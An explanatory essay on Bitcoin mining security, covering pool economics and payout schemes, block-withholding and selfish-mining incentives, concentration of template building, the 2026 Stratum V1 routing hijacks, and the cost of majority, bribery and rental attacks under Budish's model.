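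The simplest explanation is that the attack wouldn't be profitable. An attacker needs either a third of the hashrate or a reliable advantage in ties, and Qubic's attempt shows that such an advantage is hard to get. Qubic controlled a large pool and was openly trying to exploit withheld blocks, but γ stayed near zero. Bitcoin's pools may be better or worse connected than Monero's, so the measurement doesn't apply directly to Bitcoin, but it weakens the assumption that a determined attacker can easily push γ towards 1.

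Another common explanation is the delay before any profit, which Doger and Ulukus put at several weeks or more on Bitcoin. They report that researchers have long considered it one of the main reasons the attack is rare. The delay alone seems unlikely to deter a miner with 40% of the hashrate, since a company that buys machines to run for years can wait 34 days. It is a more serious obstacle near the threshold. A 35% attacker would have to wait more than three months, and its margin is so thin that a modest fall in its share of the hashrate would wipe out the profit. Qubic's losses on Monero, where the difficulty responds quickly, also suggest that delay is not the only obstacle.

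The standard models also leave out the difficulty of keeping withheld blocks secret. A pool has to tell its members which block to build on, and anyone can join a public pool and read the instructions. Qubic hid its blocks better over time, but only by encrypting messages and concentrating control of its network. A miner who owned all of her machines would not have this problem, but she would need a third of the network's hardware.

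Fear of damaging Bitcoin is the hardest explanation to test. Mining machines built for Bitcoin have few other uses, so their owners would lose money if an attack lowered the price, and members might abandon a pool that carried one out. Monero's price barely changed during Qubic's campaign, which suggests that selfish mining can have little effect on price when it fails. No one has observed a profitable attack by one of Bitcoin's largest pools, which could affect the price very differently.

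These obstacles protect Bitcoin only against this form of withholding. A miner can also join a competitor's pool, collect a share of its rewards and hold back the complete solutions she finds. Doger and Ulukus found that a refined version of this attack can be profitable from the start, before any difficulty adjustment, and that small pools are the most exposed.

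## Why miners join large pools and who chooses the transactions

Almost nobody mines Bitcoin alone. *Who Sets Bitcoin's Mempool Policy?* (Kumar, 2026) examined the 124,395 blocks found between 29 June 2024 and 3 November 2026 and matched all but 75 to a known pool. Pools turn a rare, large reward into a steady income. In return, most members let the pool's operator decide which transactions to confirm and which earlier block to build on.

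### Steadier income

Suppose Alice has one hundred-thousandth of Bitcoin's hashrate. The network adds about 52,560 blocks a year, so she can expect to find one about every 1.9 years. At the current reward of 3.125 bitcoins per block, she would earn an average of 1.64 bitcoins a year. But she has to pay for electricity every month, and she has a 59% chance of finding no blocks in any given year and a 35% chance of finding none in two.

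When a miner joins a pool, its operator sends her a block template and a part of the search that no other member is covering. She reports partial solutions, which are hashes that miss Bitcoin's target but meet an easier one set by the pool. These are useless to the network, but they show how much work she has done. If she finds a full solution, she can't keep the reward, because the template contains the transaction that pays it to the pool, and changing that transaction would change the hash.

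A pool with 20% of the hashrate finds about 29 blocks a day. Alice does one twenty-thousandth of its work and gets about 0.00016 bitcoins from each block. She still averages 1.64 bitcoins a year, minus the operator's fee, but her monthly income now typically deviates from the average by about 3.4%, compared with 15% in a pool with 1% of the hashrate. The deviation is 1/√n, where n is the expected number of blocks the pool finds in a month, so a pool must quadruple in size to halve the deviation.

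These figures assume that the pool pays only when it finds a block. Members then bear the risk of bad luck, which gives them a reason to prefer a large pool. The simplest such scheme divides each reward according to the work done since the pool's last block. This encourages members to leave after a long time without a block, because new work then earns a smaller share of the next reward. Many pools avoid this by dividing each reward according to a fixed amount of recent work, however many blocks the pool found in that time.

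Other pools pay per share, "share" being the trade's name for a partial solution. The operator pays for each one at a fixed rate, whether or not the pool finds a block. If a partial solution has difficulty d, the network's difficulty is D, the block reward is B and the pool's fee is f, the member receives

(1 − f) × B × d/D

Alice's income then doesn't depend on the pool's luck at all. The operator bears the risk instead, and has to keep paying through every unlucky stretch. Treating the operator's balance as a random walk with a small upward drift gives the reserve needed to keep the chance of ever running out of money below δ:

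R ≈ B × ln(1/δ) / 2f

With a 2% fee and a 0.1% chance of ruin, the reserve is about 173 block rewards, or 540 bitcoins. The formula does not include the pool's size, so a small pool needs the same reserve as a large one. A pool with 20% of the hashrate collects about 210 block rewards a year in fees and could build up the reserve in ten months. A pool with 1% would need 16 years. Payment per share removes the members' reason to prefer a large pool, but the reserve it requires makes it hard for a small pool to offer the terms they want.

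### Cheap power, special chips and fast connections

Size also helps the owners of mining machines. A machine drawing 3.5 kilowatts uses 84 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs $3.36 at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour and $6.72 at 8 cents. It finds the same number of blocks on average at either price. If rising difficulty cuts its earnings to $5 a day, only an owner paying 4 cents will keep it running. Large companies can sign long contracts with power producers and buy machines in bulk, so they are more likely to survive.

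The machines contain chips called ASICs, which only compute Bitcoin's hash function. *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (Ju, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used China's ban on mining to test whether such specialised equipment slows a network's recovery from a shock. China announced the ban in May 2021, and local authorities enforced it over the following months. Before the ban, about 75% of Bitcoin's hashrate and about 25% of Ethereum's was in China. Ethereum still used proof of work at the time, but its miners mostly used general-purpose graphics cards. Bitcoin's hashrate fell by 51% from its peak and Ethereum's by 26%.

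Ju and colleagues measured concentration by Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where each p is one producer's share of the day's blocks. An entropy of H bits corresponds to 2^H producers of equal size. Bitcoin's entropy was around 3.7 bits, equivalent to 13 equal producers. After the ban it fell by about 0.21 bits relative to Ethereum's, like a drop from 13 equal producers to 11, and it took more than six months to recover. Ju and colleagues' explanation is that owners of graphics cards could resell them, move them or rent computers elsewhere, while owners of ASICs had to ship heavy machines abroad and lose income in the meantime, which only the largest could easily afford.

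The evidence for the fall is stronger than the evidence for the explanation. Because the ban hit Bitcoin about twice as hard, Ju and colleagues added each chain's drop in hashrate to their main equation as a control. But with only two chains and one fixed figure for each, the control is an exact combination of terms already in the equation, so the regression cannot separate the effect of inflexible chips from that of a bigger shock. They also ran checks using monthly hashrates by country. They acknowledge that specialised machines have an advantage too, because their owners have no other use for them and tend to keep mining when the coin's price falls.

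Large pools also lose slightly fewer blocks to accidental forks, because a pool doesn't compete with itself. If a new block takes two seconds to reach other miners, the chance that one of them finds a competing block in the meantime is about (1 − α) × 2/600, where α is the finder's share of the hashrate. That is 0.33% for a tiny miner and 0.23% for a pool with 30% of the hashrate. This advantage matters to a business with thin margins, but it affects profit much less than differences in electricity prices do.

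In *Scarcity Is Not Enough*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) argue that concentration results from the resource miners compete with, whatever the protocol's rules. They consider resources that people can divide, reuse and move between identities, and that give influence in proportion to the amount held. They prove that a stock of such a resource, bought once, can support the influence of s participants for T periods at a cost that grows more slowly than s × T. Mining machines fit this description, but electricity doesn't, because miners have to keep buying it. The theorem therefore covers only part of the cost of mining Bitcoin, and it doesn't show that one owner will end up with most of the machines.

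### Pools that sabotage each other

A pool can withhold blocks from a competitor by having some of its machines join the competitor under other names. The machines submit partial solutions, which the competitor pays for, and discard full ones. According to Eyal's *The Miner's Dilemma* (2014), Rosenfeld described this in 2011 as sabotage that costs the saboteur money. Courtois and Bahack later showed that it can be profitable, and Eyal analyzed what happens when pools do it to each other.

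In a simple example, two pools, A and B, each have 25% of the network's hashrate, charge no fee, and pay miners only when the pool finds a block. A pool attacks by moving machines with 4% of the network's hashrate into the other pool, where they produce no blocks. If only A attacks, the remaining 96% of the hashrate produces all the blocks. A finds 21/96 of them, or 21.88%. B finds 25/96, or 26.04%, but divides its reward over 29 units of work, 4 of which belong to A. A therefore receives another 3.59% of the total rewards, which brings its share to 25.47%.

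| | B does not attack | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A does not attack | A 25.00%, B 25.00% | A 22.45%, B 25.47% |
| A attacks | A 25.47%, B 22.45% | A 22.83%, B 22.83% |

A and B each earn more by attacking, whatever the other does. If both attack, each earns less than if neither had, and the share of income going to miners outside the two pools rises from 50% to 54.3%. Eyal called this the miner's dilemma, after the prisoner's dilemma. Pools can also choose how many machines to send. *The Tight Bound for Pure Price of Anarchy* (2021) reports that later researchers proved the game between two pools always has a stable outcome, in which neither gains by changing that number. In the stable outcome for two 25% pools in Eyal's model, each sends about 3.7% of the network's hashrate and earns 23.0% of the income.

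As in selfish mining, A profits only after the difficulty falls. Until then, it earns the equivalent of 24.45% of normal rewards if it attacks alone. The attack is more dangerous to a pool that pays per share, because the operator pays the infiltrators at the full rate. B would pay for 29 units of work but receive blocks from only 25 of them, and no ordinary fee could cover the resulting loss of 14% of its payments.

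B would notice within the first month that something was wrong. Based on the work reported to it, B would expect about 1,250 blocks that month but find only about 1,080, a gap nearly five times the normal random variation. But B could not easily tell who was responsible. If A spread the infiltrating machines over 4,000 accounts, each account would be the same size as Alice, who can go two years without finding a block even when she mines honestly.

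*Examining Attacks on Consensus and Incentive Systems in Proof-of-Work Blockchains* (2024) describes the contest between pools as a repeated prisoner's dilemma because they compete every day. In a repeated game, the threat of retaliation can deter pools from attacking each other, but a pool has to know who attacked it. In another version of the attack, the infiltrator withholds a full solution and submits it to the victim pool only when a miner outside the pool finds a block. This causes a fork, and if the pool's block wins, the infiltrator collects a share of the reward. Doger and Ulukus report that in this version the larger pool can sometimes avoid the dilemma and gain even when both pools attack.

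### What a pool operator controls

A pool's operator can leave Alice's payment out of every block the pool mines, or accept a private fee to include someone else's. It can direct members' machines to work on a secret branch, as in selfish mining, and with enough hashrate it can reverse payments. Like any other miner, it can't take other people's coins or create extra ones. An operator that owns few machines has this power only while members stay connected.

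Pool members usually see little of the block they are working on. Under Stratum V1, the messaging protocol most miners have used since 2012, the pool sends them a few hashes that summarise the transactions. They can see which earlier block they are extending but not which payments the operator has left out.

She also can't be sure that the instructions come from her pool. *SECURITY ALERT*, published on 25 November 2026 by Braiins, which runs a pool and sells mining software, described a series of hijackings that month. The attacker misdirected internet traffic between miners and pools and posed as the pool. Stratum V1 doesn't encrypt messages or let the miner check who sent them. Three machines in Brazil lost their connections and reconnected to what looked like the same address. The difficulty of the partial solutions demanded from them then rose in steps to 536,870,912, far above anything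 their pool had sent. The machines kept running at full speed, but the pool's dashboard showed no work from them.

Braiins counted 19 episodes in Latin America between 7 and 12 November, each affecting 120 to 400 mining sites. Four more followed on 20 November, mostly in Europe, affecting up to 1,600 sites each and lasting 6 to 49 minutes. The largest diverted 1.9 exahashes (1.9 billion billion guesses) per second, or about 0.2% of Bitcoin's hashrate, which was far too little to threaten the ledger. The diverted rewards came to less than $17,000, according to EconoTimes' *Braiins Says BGP Campaign Affected More Than 1,000 Mining Sites* (2026). But Braiins, which sells a remedy, says that the vast majority of Bitcoin's hashrate still uses Stratum V1 and that someone has used the same routing technique against addresses that host most of the large pools. An attacker who succeeded on that scale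 would briefly control the templates of many pools at once.

In ordinary times, operators use their control over templates to decide which kinds of transaction get into Bitcoin's blocks. Each node has a policy on which unconfirmed transactions to store and pass on. Bitcoin Core, the software most nodes run, sets the defaults, but a pool may mine any valid transaction. Kumar worked out when 22 pools adopted seven policy changes made between 2024 and 2026. A pool may fail to mine a new kind of transaction because nobody is sending any, so he compared each pool with the others over the same stretch of blocks. He tested the method on Taproot, a 2021 upgrade that every up-to-date pool could use from the same day, and correctly found no delay.

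When a change was profitable, pools adopted it before it became the default in Bitcoin Core. By 22 July 2025, half the hashrate was mining transactions with fees below 1 satoshi (a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin) per unit of size, 43 days before Bitcoin Core released a version with a lower minimum fee. No version of the software passed on such transactions by default at the time. Pools only had to change a setting, and these transactions brought them 3.1% of their fee income.

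Four other changes protected users of Lightning, a payment network built on top of Bitcoin, when they closed their accounts there. Pools needed new software to support these changes, which brought in at most 0.016% of their fee income. It took between 8 and 20 months for pools with half the hashrate to adopt them. For two of the changes, the share of hashrate supporting them jumped from under half to over 80% within two days, around the time that Foundry, the largest pool, adopted them on 30 May 2026. A few companies delayed these changes without needing to oppose them, because they had no financial reason to update their software.

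Profit doesn't explain every case. Before analysing the data, Kumar wrote down a test of whether pools adopt a change early whenever it needs only a new setting, and the test failed. The test concerned transactions carrying large amounts of arbitrary data, which earned pools almost nothing and were disputed among Bitcoin users. By May 2026, half the hashrate was mining the simplest kind, so these transactions were reaching the ledger even though 69% of reachable nodes still refused by default to pass them on.

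### Fewer template builders than pool names

In November 2025, Foundry and AntPool together had about 43% of Bitcoin's hashrate. AntPool found 24,153 of the blocks in Kumar's data, or 19.4%. Its share was about the same at the end of the period, when it found 3,511 of the roughly 18,000 blocks between 2 July and 3 November 2026. Since Foundry found more blocks than AntPool, the two must have found at least 38.8% of the blocks over the whole period.

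Some of the smaller pools may not be independent. The pseudonymous researcher 0xB10C found that AntPool and several others mined nearly identical sets of transactions and sent their members the same invalid instructions. Besides AntPool, eight pools in this group each found at least 100 blocks in Kumar's data, 14,709 in total. Together with AntPool, they found 31.2% of all blocks. Adding Foundry, which found more blocks than AntPool, gives a majority. If one operator built all of the group's templates, Bitcoin's Nakamoto coefficient would therefore have been 2 over this period. But the majority is narrow, and it disappears if Luxor, the least certain member of the group, was independent and Foundry was only slightly larger than AntPool.

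Kumar's results suggest that the pools in the group share something, but it may not be an operator. All eight lowered their minimum fee within 11 days of AntPool. But seven of them never adopted any of the four Lightning rules, all of which AntPool had adopted by mid-June 2025. If six of those seven, all except Luxor, had mined one new transaction type as often as other pools did, they would have included it in about 1,835 blocks. They included it in none, so they cannot have been copying AntPool's current templates block for block. Kumar's simplest explanation is that they use older template software, either shared or of the same kind, with settings their operators can change.

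Braiins Pool, the eighth, seems to have replaced its software at the end of June 2026. Before then it had mined none of these transactions in 1,528 blocks, although Kumar would have expected 169. It then adopted all four rules and one of the data rules within two days. A supplier of shared software has less power than a shared operator would have, but a fault or a secret instruction in the software could still affect several pools at once.

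At least one pool, TrustPool, uses the templates of a larger pool, ViaBTC, so Kumar counts TrustPool's blocks as ViaBTC's. A small pool that wants to pay per share has a financial reason to do this, because it could pass both its members' work and the risk of bad luck to a pool with a larger reserve. Blocks alone don't show how many pools have such an arrangement.

The number of pools is also shrinking. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance opened a pool in April 2020 that at one point had more than 2% of the hashrate. In October 2026 it announced that it would disconnect miners on 10 November and close its related services, according to CFi.CN's *币安比特币矿池一周仅挖出一个区块 即将停止运营* (2026). The pool's hashrate had fallen from about 26 exahashes per second in December 2025 to about 9.2 in October. In the week before it closed, it found one of about 925 blocks. At its October hashrate, it would have found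 eight or nine on average, with about a 0.2% chance of finding one or none, so most of its remaining miners had probably already left. Another exchange, OKX, had closed its pool in February 2024, citing "business adjustments", according to The Block's *OKX set to phase out its mining pool and related services* (2024).

CFi.CN expected the closure of Binance's mining pool to increase the shares of Foundry, AntPool and F2Pool. Binance was one of the pools whose templates resembled AntPool's, so its closure may not have reduced the number of independent template builders. If its miners moved to AntPool, the combined share of the pools with similar templates would stay the same.

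### Whether miners would leave a dangerous pool

Defenders of Bitcoin point out that a pool's hashrate belongs to its members. Members can switch pools by entering a new address, and they lose money if an attack reduces the coin's value. In June 2014, the pool GHash.io briefly found more than half of Bitcoin's blocks. Some miners left after a public outcry, and in July the pool promised to stay below 40%. Its share soon fell without a change to Bitcoin's rules.

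The details of the GHash.io episode are less reassuring. The pool said in January 2014 that it would avoid reaching a majority, but it reached one five months later. Miners and the press could see the danger because the pool labelled its blocks, but labels would not reveal a single party building templates for several differently named pools. They also had time to react. A pool that used its majority without warning could reverse recent payments within hours, and its dashboard could look normal while it did so.

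The economists Cong, He and Li argue more generally in *Decentralized Mining in Centralized Pools* (2021) that miners can reduce their risk without joining a giant pool, just as investors can own shares in two companies without the companies merging. If Alice puts half of her machines in each of two pools with 10% of the hashrate, her income varies exactly as much as it would in one pool with 20%. In their model, some miners rarely reconsider where they mine. Large pools have more of these miners and charge higher fees, which drives miners who do reconsider to smaller pools, so large pools grow more slowly than small ones. The economists found the same pattern of fees and growth in data on Bitcoin pools.

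This is a good reason to doubt that one pool must eventually absorb all the others, but a weaker argument that the present level of concentration is safe. Alice's example holds when the members bear the risk, but under payment per share the operator bears it, and the operator of a small pool needs as large a reserve as the operator of a big one. Members who receive the same fixed payment everywhere also have less reason to split their machines between pools. The model concerns miners' income, while the harm from a pool that refuses certain payments falls mainly on people who don't mine.

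Binance's decline shows that miners move in large numbers when they have a reason. Those miners had a deadline and a public notice, but a member whose pool quietly left out some transactions would receive the same pay as before and might never learn of it.

### Templates built by miners

Several systems separate the sharing of rewards from the choice of transactions. Stratum V2 encrypts the connection between miner and pool and lets the miner verify the pool's identity. Its optional job declaration feature also lets a miner build her own template and submit it to the pool. The pool OCEAN offers a similar system called DATUM. In P2Pool v2, every participant gets templates from her own Bitcoin node. If miners built their own templates, a pool would still distribute the rewards, but a government that wanted to block a payment would have to deal with many template builders.

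So far almost no miners use these systems. The first known Bitcoin block made with Stratum V2 job declaration dates from June 2026, and Kumar found that all three systems were still too small in early November to measure separately. The original P2Pool, an older attempt to run a pool without an operator, found two of the 124,395 blocks. OCEAN's total would overstate the use of miner-built templates, since its members have also been able to use templates supplied by the pool. Wider use of Stratum V2 would not necessarily mean that more miners choose their own transactions, because a miner can adopt it for the encryption, which would have stopped the November hijackings, and still leave the choice of transactions to the pool.

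Miners have little to gain from building their own templates. Fees are currently so low that Alice's 1.64 bitcoins a year come with only about 0.01 bitcoins in fees. Even if her templates collected 10% more in fees than the pool's, and the pool passed all of the extra on to her, she would earn only another 0.001 bitcoins a year, and she would have to run a node and keep its software up to date. Pools that pay per share also have a reason to be wary of miners' templates, since they would owe Alice the same amount even if hers left out the best-paying transactions. To avoid this, they would have to check every template or pay miners according to the fees in their templates. Miners who build their own templates mainly benefit people whose payments a large pool might one day refuse, but those people can't pay Alice for this in advance.

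## What a majority attack costs under proof of work

Someone with more than half of the hashrate can reverse a payment to Bob no matter how many blocks he waits for. His only protection is that the attack may cost more than it earns. The economist Eric Budish worked out what this protection costs the network. *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* (Budish, 2018) predicted that someone would attack Bitcoin if it became important enough, for instance as a store of value like gold. A longer version of the argument, *Trust at Scale* (Budish, 2024), is based on three equations.

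### Three equations

Let N be the honest miners' hashrate, c the cost of running one unit of it for the ten minutes an average block takes, and B the reward for a block. The cost includes electricity and the use of the machines. If B is more than miners spend in total, new miners join, and if it is less, some switch off. Spending therefore moves towards the reward:

N × c = B

An attacker brings in A times the honest hashrate, where A is greater than 1, and runs it for t block intervals. If a successful attack is worth V, it is unprofitable only when

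A × t × N × c > V

Since N × c equals B, the network is safe only if

B > V / (A × t)

The network has to pay B every ten minutes for as long as it runs, while an attacker gains V from a single attack. Budish compares this to a bank that cannot call the police or send robbers to prison, and so needs enough guards at the door at all times to outnumber any gang. If the amount worth stealing grows a thousandfold, spending on guards must grow a thousandfold too.

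There is good evidence that hashrate follows rewards. Bitcoin and Bitcoin Cash use the same hash function, so a miner can switch between them at almost no cost. *Pricing Security in Proof-of-Work Systems* (Bissias, Böhme and colleagues, 2022) reports that from 2018 to 2021, the relative value of the two coins' rewards predicted how miners divided their hashrate between them with an error of less than 1%. This doesn't prove that miners make no profit, and those with cheap power surely make some. If honest miners spend less than B, an attacker can outspend them for less than the equations imply.

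### The price of one attack

Budish uses a reward of $250,000 per block, the value of 3.125 bitcoins at $80,000 each. In six block intervals, an attacker with 1.05 times the honest hashrate spends 1.05 × 6 × $250,000, or about $1.6 million, before collecting any rewards. However, six intervals are usually not enough. An attacker with such a narrow majority gains only one block on the public chain every 20 intervals, and has only about a 42% chance of being ahead when the public chain reaches its sixth block. Finishing the attack would take seven hours on average and cost about $11 million.

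An attack with a larger majority costs more per hour but finishes sooner. The figures below apply Budish's results to an attack that must replace six blocks.

| Attacker's hashrate, relative to honest miners | Share of the total | Average duration | Cost before rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 times | 51% | 7.1 hours | $11.1 million |
| 1.2 times | 55% | 2.2 hours | $4.0 million |
| 1.57 times (cheapest) | 61% | 1.2 hours | $2.9 million |
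| 2 times | 67% | 1.1 hours | $3.2 million |
| 5 times | 83% | 1.0 hour | $7.5 million |

In Budish's main example, the attacker spreads its payments over six blocks, and the recipients wait for another six before handing anything over. The cheapest attack then costs 20 times the block reward, so a $250,000 reward protects only against thefts of up to $5 million. To deter a $1 billion theft, the reward would have to be $50 million per block, or $2.6 trillion a year. With 2,000 transactions in a block, that is $25,000 per transaction, however small the payment. Deterring a $40 billion theft would cost about as much a year as world GDP in 2023.

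Recipients can reduce these sums by waiting longer. If an attacker had to replace a week of blocks, a reward of $250,000 per block would deter thefts of up to about $275 million. Deterring a $1 billion theft would take about $910,000 per block, almost four times Budish's figure for the actual reward. Few people would want to wait a week for every large payment.

A thief would also struggle to steal $1 billion this way today, because the thief would need victims willing to make irreversible payments of that much within hours. Budish argues that if banks and companies came to use Bitcoin for ordinary large payments, such victims would be easy to find, and the reward to miners would have to rise accordingly.

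### Rewards that refund the attacker

The cost so far leaves out block rewards, which the attacker collects if its branch wins. The cheapest six-block attack produces 11.7 blocks on average, and their rewards are worth $2.9 million, exactly the cost of the hashrate. Budish proves that the net cost of an attack is zero if the attacker is as efficient as honest miners, the difficulty does not change during the attack and the coin keeps its price. He also cites later work that accounts for transaction fees and finds that the net cost could be slightly negative for an attacker who was already mining.

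These conditions are unrealistic, but relaxing them may not help much. Suppose that the attacker's costs are higher than honest miners' by a fraction x and that the attack lowers the coin's price by a fraction d. The net cost is then

A × t × B × (x + d) + d × V

The last term accounts for the fall in value of the double-spent coins, which the attacker still holds. If the attacker's costs are 10% higher, the coin's price falls by 20% and the attacker steals $1 billion, it loses about $0.9 million on mining and $200 million on the coins, leaving a profit of about $799 million.

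### Machines that lose their value

The main reply to Budish is that mining Bitcoin takes specialised machines, so an attacker can't just rent a few hours of ordinary computing. Budish estimates that all of Amazon's cloud computers would supply about 0.05% of Bitcoin's hashrate. An outsider would have to buy as many mining machines as everyone else already owns. In August 2023 that meant about 2.3 million of the latest model, which would have cost about $11.5 billion at retail. If the attack destroyed confidence in Bitcoin, the attacker would lose the machines' whole value (a stock) instead of a few hours' running costs (a flow).

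Budish calculates this stock from the reward. Let C be the price of enough machines for one unit of hashrate, μ the share of miners' spending that goes on machines, and r the cost of owning a machine for one block interval as a fraction of its price. All the machines together are then worth

N × C = μ × B / r

Budish takes μ as 40%. Mining is risky and machines go out of date quickly, so he puts the annual cost of owning one at 50% of its price, or about 0.0008% per block. The machines are then worth 0.4 × $250,000 / 0.000008, or $12.5 billion, close to the retail estimate. An attacker who will lose them all has no reason to attack for less than that. The reward needed to deter a $1 billion theft falls by a factor of 2,500, from $50 million per block to $20,000. Budish describes the difference as three to four orders of magnitude and accepts that it may explain why nobody has carried out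 a majority attack on Bitcoin, whose market value has exceeded $1 trillion.

The price doesn't have to fall to zero for this to work. Out of every $100 of revenue, miners spend $60 on electricity and $40 on machines. If the price permanently falls by 20%, revenue drops to $80 and electricity still costs $60, so only $20 is left for the machines, which lose half their value. A 40% fall makes them worthless. In the example above, a 20% fall left the thief with $799 million, but a thief that had bought $12.5 billion of machines would also lose $6.25 billion on them.

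This protection is weaker for coins that share a hashing algorithm with a larger one. Bissias and colleagues point out that a mining chip is tied to one algorithm but can mine any coin that uses it. If a coin attracts 1% of the hashrate for its algorithm, miners with slightly more than another 1% can attack it and then go back to mining the larger coin, and their machines will be worth as much as before.

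The reply also assumes that whoever directs the attack owns the machines, but a pool operator does not. With a 2% fee, the operators of pools with half of Bitcoin's hashrate would earn about 526 block rewards a year, or $131 million. Losing that business would deter them much less than losing half of the world's mining machines, worth about $6.3 billion. The pools' members would bear that larger loss.

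### Profiting from the collapse

Budish responds that a currency protected by the threat of its own collapse invites attackers who want it to collapse. Kroll, Davey and Felten (2013), in *The Economics of Bitcoin Mining, or Bitcoin in the Presence of Adversaries*, called this kind of attack a Goldfinger attack, after the film villain who plans to make the gold in Fort Knox radioactive so that his own gold will be worth more. They suggested that the attacker might be a government enforcing its laws, a protest movement or an investor who had bet on the price falling.

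Kroll and colleagues modelled the attack as a game in which Bitcoin's users first choose how much to pay miners, and the attacker then decides whether to spend more than that to destroy the currency. If the currency is worth $100 billion to its users and destroying it is worth $30 billion to the attacker, the users must pay miners $30 billion to protect it. Kroll and colleagues compare this payment to a tax on keeping the currency in existence. If destroying the currency is worth more than $100 billion to the attacker, protecting it would cost the users more than it is worth to them.

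Users may also not know how much destroying the currency is worth to the attacker. If they think any value from zero to $200 billion is equally likely, their best choice is to pay $50 billion and accept a 75% chance of losing everything. A convincing threat might then drive people away from the currency without an attack. In the model, users pay only once, but real miners must be paid every ten minutes, so the model understates the burden on users.

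In 2013 Kroll and colleagues thought that nobody could bet enough against Bitcoin to justify an attack, and considered governments the most plausible attackers. The market for such bets has since grown. According to Budish, outstanding Bitcoin futures on the main American exchanges were worth about $160 million in 2018. By April 2024 the figure was about $9 billion on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and about $24 billion across the major cryptocurrency exchanges.

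Even so, sabotage for profit would have been difficult. Suppose an attacker had bet $12 billion, half of that $24 billion market, on a fall in Bitcoin's price, and its attack made Bitcoin worthless. It would gain $12 billion, slightly less than an outsider would lose on $12.5 billion of machines. Existing miners who owned half of the machines would do much better, losing only $6.3 billion. But if the price fell by only 20%, these miners would gain $2.4 billion on the bet and lose $3.1 billion on their machines. Placing such a large bet would also move the price, and an exchange that suspected the winner might refuse to pay. A government would face none of these problems, because it would not need to make a profit.

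### Renting and bribing miners

Nakamoto expected a majority miner to behave because honest mining would be more profitable. Bonneau (2016), in *Why Buy When You Can Rent?*, pointed out that someone who controls a majority only briefly has no future mining income to protect. Someone who only rents machines also has no hardware of their own to lose.

Such an attacker could hire hashrate through online markets. Bonneau found that these markets charged up to 3% more than the hashrate was expected to earn. The attacker could also open a pool that pays members more than their work is worth, or leave money on its secret branch for miners who extend it. With the last method, the attacker pays only if its branch wins, so the miners bear the risk of failure. In each case, the rewards on the winning branch cover most of the cost, and the attacker's net expense is the premium. At 3%, the cheapest six-block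 attack would cost 11.7 × 0.03 × $250,000, or about $88,000.

Bonneau did not claim the attack was practical. He thought the most plausible obstacle was miners' reluctance to damage the currency that pays them. But each miner receives her whole bribe and bears only part of the damage, so he feared that miners acting separately would accept the bribes.

Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, calculated how much decentralization reduces the price of an attack. If an attack ended mining for good, 1,000 miners of equal size would together lose about 200,000 block rewards, or almost four years of revenue. At $250,000 per block, an attacker would have to pay $50 billion, or $50 million each, to compensate them in full. But each miner's decision has only about a 0.1% chance of changing the outcome, so joining costs her about $50,000 in expectation. The attacker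 can therefore win over all 1,000 miners for about $50 million, plus $3 million for the rewards they give up during a two-hour attack. If the miners are sure that the attack will succeed regardless, the $3 million is enough.

Dividing the hashrate among many small miners protects against a single miner seizing control, but it therefore also makes the miners cheaper to bribe. Newman's scheme works only if most of the hashrate belongs to small miners who decide for themselves and believe the attacker will pay. On Bitcoin, most miners leave the choice of branch to a few pool operators. An operator with 20% of the hashrate knows that its decision can affect whether the attack succeeds, although its members would bear most of the loss if it did.

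Software could make the promise credible. *Smart Contracts and Bribes* (2018), a Bentham's Gaze blog post on research by Patrick McCorry, Alexander Hicks and Sarah Meiklejohn, describes programs on a blockchain that pay for attacks without requiring miners to trust the briber. One pays in a currency other than the one under attack, such as ether for damaging Bitcoin, so the bribe keeps its value if the attack succeeds. An attacker with a minority of the hashrate could also recruit help by attaching very large fees to transactions on its own branch. Liao and Katz call this a whale attack in *Incentivizing Double-Spend Collusion in Bitcoin*.

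Other people would have reasons to bid against the attacker. Miners who found the six threatened blocks would lose $1.5 million in rewards, so they could offer up to that amount to anyone who defended the blocks. The victim could offer up to the full value of the theft. *Double-Spend Counterattacks* (Moroz, Aronoff and colleagues, 2020) models a victim who responds with a majority attack to restore the original chain. The contest becomes a war of attrition, in which each side pays to continue and hopes the other will give up. The threat of such a contest can deter the thief. Cheap rented hashrate helps the victim as much as the attacker. Budish replies that every large recipient of bitcoin would then have to be ready to mount a majority attack at a moment's notice.

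### Help from outside the protocol

Bitcoin's users could also respond to a theft by agreeing to ignore the attacker's chain. They could also change the hash function, which would make the attacker's machines useless, along with everyone else's. Miners would then have to use ordinary computers until someone designed new chips. Anyone could rent these computers, so a second attack would cost only a few hours' rental. Budish adds that a bank robbed of billions would depend on an informal community to decide whether it deserved its money back.

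Courts and police could also pursue the thief. Budish agrees that this would work, but argues that a system relying on it abandons Nakamoto's goal of making payments secure without trusting any institution. He also thinks that legal protection is far cheaper on a large scale, because the same courts and prisons deter crimes against millions of people. This is a strong objection to Bitcoin as a replacement for the law, but a weaker reason to expect an attack, since an identifiable thief would risk prison whatever Nakamoto intended.

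### The electricity bill

Mining also harms people who have nothing to do with Bitcoin. Miners pay for their electricity, but not for the pollution from generating it or for any increase in their neighbours' power bills.

Bitcoin's miners made about 1.04 × 10²¹ guesses per second at the difficulty set on 27 November 2026. If their machines used an average of 15 to 25 joules per trillion guesses, they drew 16 to 26 gigawatts, or about 140 to 230 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) a year. That is roughly 0.4% to 0.7% of the world's electricity, within the range of 0.3% to 0.8% that Budish quotes from 2022. An estimate based on free entry is similar, at about 158 terawatt-hours a year if miners spend 60% of each $250,000 block reward on power at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

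Shepherd (2026), in *Dead-end bitcoin mining wastes as much energy as Switzerland's entire hydropower generation*, reported on research into the mining energy lost when miners compete for the same coins. This competition is hard to remove from proof of work because an attacker has to match the expense of all the miners' failed guesses.

The harm depends on where the power comes from. If generating each kilowatt-hour emits 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide and each tonne does $100 of damage, a miner who pays 5 cents for a kilowatt-hour also does 4 cents of damage to other people. At 158 terawatt-hours a year, the damage would be about $6.3 billion, compared with $13.1 billion in mining rewards. A miner using hydropower that nobody else could have used would do almost no damage.

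More efficient machines don't reduce the waste. If a new chip halves the energy needed for each guess, miners make more guesses until their spending again matches the reward. Selling something useful produced by mining wouldn't help either, because Kroll and colleagues showed that miners would then spend more. For example, if every $100 of mining produced $30 worth of saleable heat, a $100 reward would support about $143 of mining, and the cost after selling the heat would still be $100. Useful work reduces the waste only if its benefits go to people other than the miner.

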